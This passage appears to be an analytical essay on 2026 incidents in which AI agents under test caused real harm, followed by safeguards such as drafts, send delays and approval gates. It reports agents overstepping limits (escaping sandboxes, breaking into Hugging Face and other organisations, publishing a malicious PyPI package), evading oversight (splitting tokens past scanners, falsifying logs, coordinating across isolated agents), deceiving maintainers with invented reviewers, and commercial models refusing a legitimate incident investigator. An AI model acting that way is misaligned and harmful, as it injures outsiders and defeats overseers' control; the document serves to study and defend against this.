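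OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen the method. Six later record entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The leak did no obvious harm and probably helped the contest. But if the pull request had contained customer records, closing it would have been too late to keep outsiders from seeing them.

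OpenAI paused the model's internal use and added a monitor that follows the whole session instead of checking each action alone. OpenAI had seen the model split an access token in two so that a scanner wouldn't recognise it, and each step of such a plan can look harmless. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier bad sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the agent was allowed to kill on that machine. It did no damage only because it timed out, so its low rating seems to depend partly on luck.

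### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The most serious incidents came from tests of how well models can hack. Testers switch off some safeguards for these tests to measure a model's full ability, so the results don't show how often ordinary products would cause similar incidents.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents had no direct internet access, but they found a flaw in a shared service that supplied their software packages and used it to reach the internet. They then used login credentials that people had left exposed online. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data into public ones.

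| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to a hacking test that is misusing the package service. They advise that the test needn't stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the service. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials. |
| 7–8 July | The tests resume, and within a day agents reach the internet again. |
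| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and the companies make the connection. |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the intrusion to learn that its own agents were probably behind it, and Hugging Face had found the intrusion first. OpenAI had a sandbox, alarms and people who responded to the alarms. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

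Three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, the agent had falsified small parts of the record, for example by making one command look like another. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed succeeded in altering the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records.

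Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company fixed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, hired outside specialists and notified law enforcement. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. Staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then had to use an open model on their own computers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

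OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created and files they had stored with another company, and it shut down the model mainly responsible. These steps could not undo the exposure of private data. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the exposed customer content consisted of five datasets that seemed related to the hacking tests, along with some records of search queries. That is a small loss for such a deep intrusion, perhaps because the agents were looking for ways to pass a test. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the incident would raise questions about liability.

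### Three victims found in old logs

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them Claude models had broken into three real organisations. The earliest runs dated from April, and Anthropic found them on 24 July. It notified the organisations three days later, and the two it could reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

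The models were told in the test instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment. Anthropic had logs of everything, but neither company had properly checked the connections beforehand or watched the logs during the tests.

In the worst case, the model obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's live data. It recognised that the system was real and continued. In another case, a newer model stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real, but by then it had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into an application.

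In the third case, a model published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then 15 systems had run it, including a scanner at a security company. The model used credentials stolen from the scanner to get further into that company's systems. Removing the package stopped new downloads but didn't clean up the systems that had already run it. Anthropic told PyPI what had happened, but its disclosure doesn't mention contacting the owners of the other 14 systems.

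Anthropic states that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked this behaviour. OpenAI makes a similar claim, based on preliminary tests in which the automatic reviewer it offers to Codex users would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined. But OpenAI ran these tests after it knew what to look for.

### Strangers who caught what the testers hadn't

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. A sandbox separated the agents from AISI's other systems. No agent tried to break out of it, and none needed to, because they already had internet access.

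In the most serious run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented people to vouch for the code and emailed the project's maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and a GitHub user warned publicly that it was malware. According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, another suspicious user tested the code in an isolated environment, but the agent briefly gained access to that environment.

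AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, up to three days after the first action, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and to notify the people involved. Later agents had already found and reused accounts and instructions left by an earlier one.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm. That seems right if harm means stolen data or infected software, but strangers spent time examining hostile code and arguing with invented reviewers. AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

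### Drafts and delays

The simplest way to keep a message correctable is to let the agent write it and have a person send it. An unsent draft has reached nobody, so any mistake in it can be fixed by editing. The restriction on sending has to be in the permissions of the agent's login or in a program between the agent and the email service, not just in the agent's instructions.

Reviewing drafts works less well in bulk. If the billing agent writes to 300 customers, an employee who has to open every draft will probably start clicking "send" without reading. It would be better to approve one template and a table of recipients and amounts, and to check a sample of the amounts against the payment records.

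With delayed sending, the message goes out by itself unless someone cancels it. Suppose an agent sends *r* messages an hour, each held for *d* hours, and someone notices a mistake after *T* hours. The number that have already gone out is

messages sent = *r* × max(0, *T* − *d*)

If an agent sends 60 messages an hour and someone notices a mistake after 40 minutes, the mistake has already reached 40 people. Holding each message for half an hour before sending it would reduce that to 10, and holding it for an hour would reduce it to zero. If nobody notices for a day, the one-hour delay stops only 60 of 1,440 messages. The incidents give some idea of how often a short delay would have been enough.

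| Action | When the people responsible noticed | Would a one-hour hold have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting Yue's email | While it was happening | Yes, if she could cancel from her phone |
| Publishing the attack on Shambaugh | Unknown, but the operator left the agent running for six days | Probably not |
| Posting the contest result | Soon afterwards | Perhaps, unless the agent got around the hold as well |
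| Breaking into Hugging Face | Nine days after it began | No |
| Publishing the PyPI package | In a review in late July | Not if Anthropic had to cancel it |
| Contacting the software maintainers | Up to three days later | Probably not |

A delay on the recipient's side would have kept the PyPI package from reaching the 15 systems that installed it. PyPI's systems needed about an hour to remove the package, and the registry could have kept it unavailable until its checks finished. The same delay would also hold up urgent security fixes.

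### Smaller audiences and replaceable keys

A company can also limit who first sees an agent's messages. If an agent can post only to an internal channel, its mistakes reach a known group of colleagues, and the company can tell all of them about an error, which it can't do with the readers of a public page. OpenAI wanted this limit for its contest result, but the model's instructions and its sandbox both failed to enforce it.

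For agents that need the internet only to look things up, the network could allow downloads and block posts. AISI is building finer controls of this kind, but they are harder to get right than they sound. Wijk and colleagues explain that OpenAI's agents left messages for one another in the package service using only the access they needed to install packages.

A victim can at least revoke stolen credentials, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found in its agents' files. But the victim also has to replace anything that can be used to gain new access. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI test found key material left over from the earlier attack and used it to create new administrator credentials. Keys that expire within minutes would reduce this risk.

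### Approval only for what leaves the boundary

The remaining option is to let the agent work freely inside a sandbox and have it ask a person before each action that would affect someone outside it. Fixing the billing bug might take 200 actions, of which perhaps three would affect outsiders: pushing the branch, sending the refunds and emailing the customers.

Approval works only if the agent can't reach outsiders by another route. It would have stopped MJ Rathbun's blog post if the operator had required approval for every post and refused this one. The agents that got out through flaws in OpenAI's sandboxes would still have escaped, because they bypassed the step where a person would have been asked.

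It also depends on whether people read the rarer prompts, and there is little direct evidence on that. People habituate to frequent prompts, which gives some reason to hope they would read rarer ones more carefully, but Anthropic's hired testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session. Yan's participants refused most of the public posts about the user's travel, but they were answering prompts throughout a short session, so the result doesn't show how people would respond to a prompt that comes once a day. A useful experiment would plant the same harmful email among three prompts for some people and among 50 for others.

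OpenAI's session monitor is close to the arrangement in question, because it interrupts people only when something looks wrong. OpenAI reports that it has tuned the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions, but it does not report how often users let a session continue when they should have stopped it.

The alert of 27 June shows that attention may not be enough. OpenAI's staff read it, investigated and correctly traced the activity to the hacking test, but they let the test continue. An approval prompt for an action that reaches outsiders should therefore show who would be affected as well as what the agent would do.

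Someone who reads an approval prompt carefully may still approve an action that harms a stranger, because the harm from a wrong answer usually falls on someone else. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun kept it running for six days after it posted an attack on Shambaugh, and might well have approved the post if asked.
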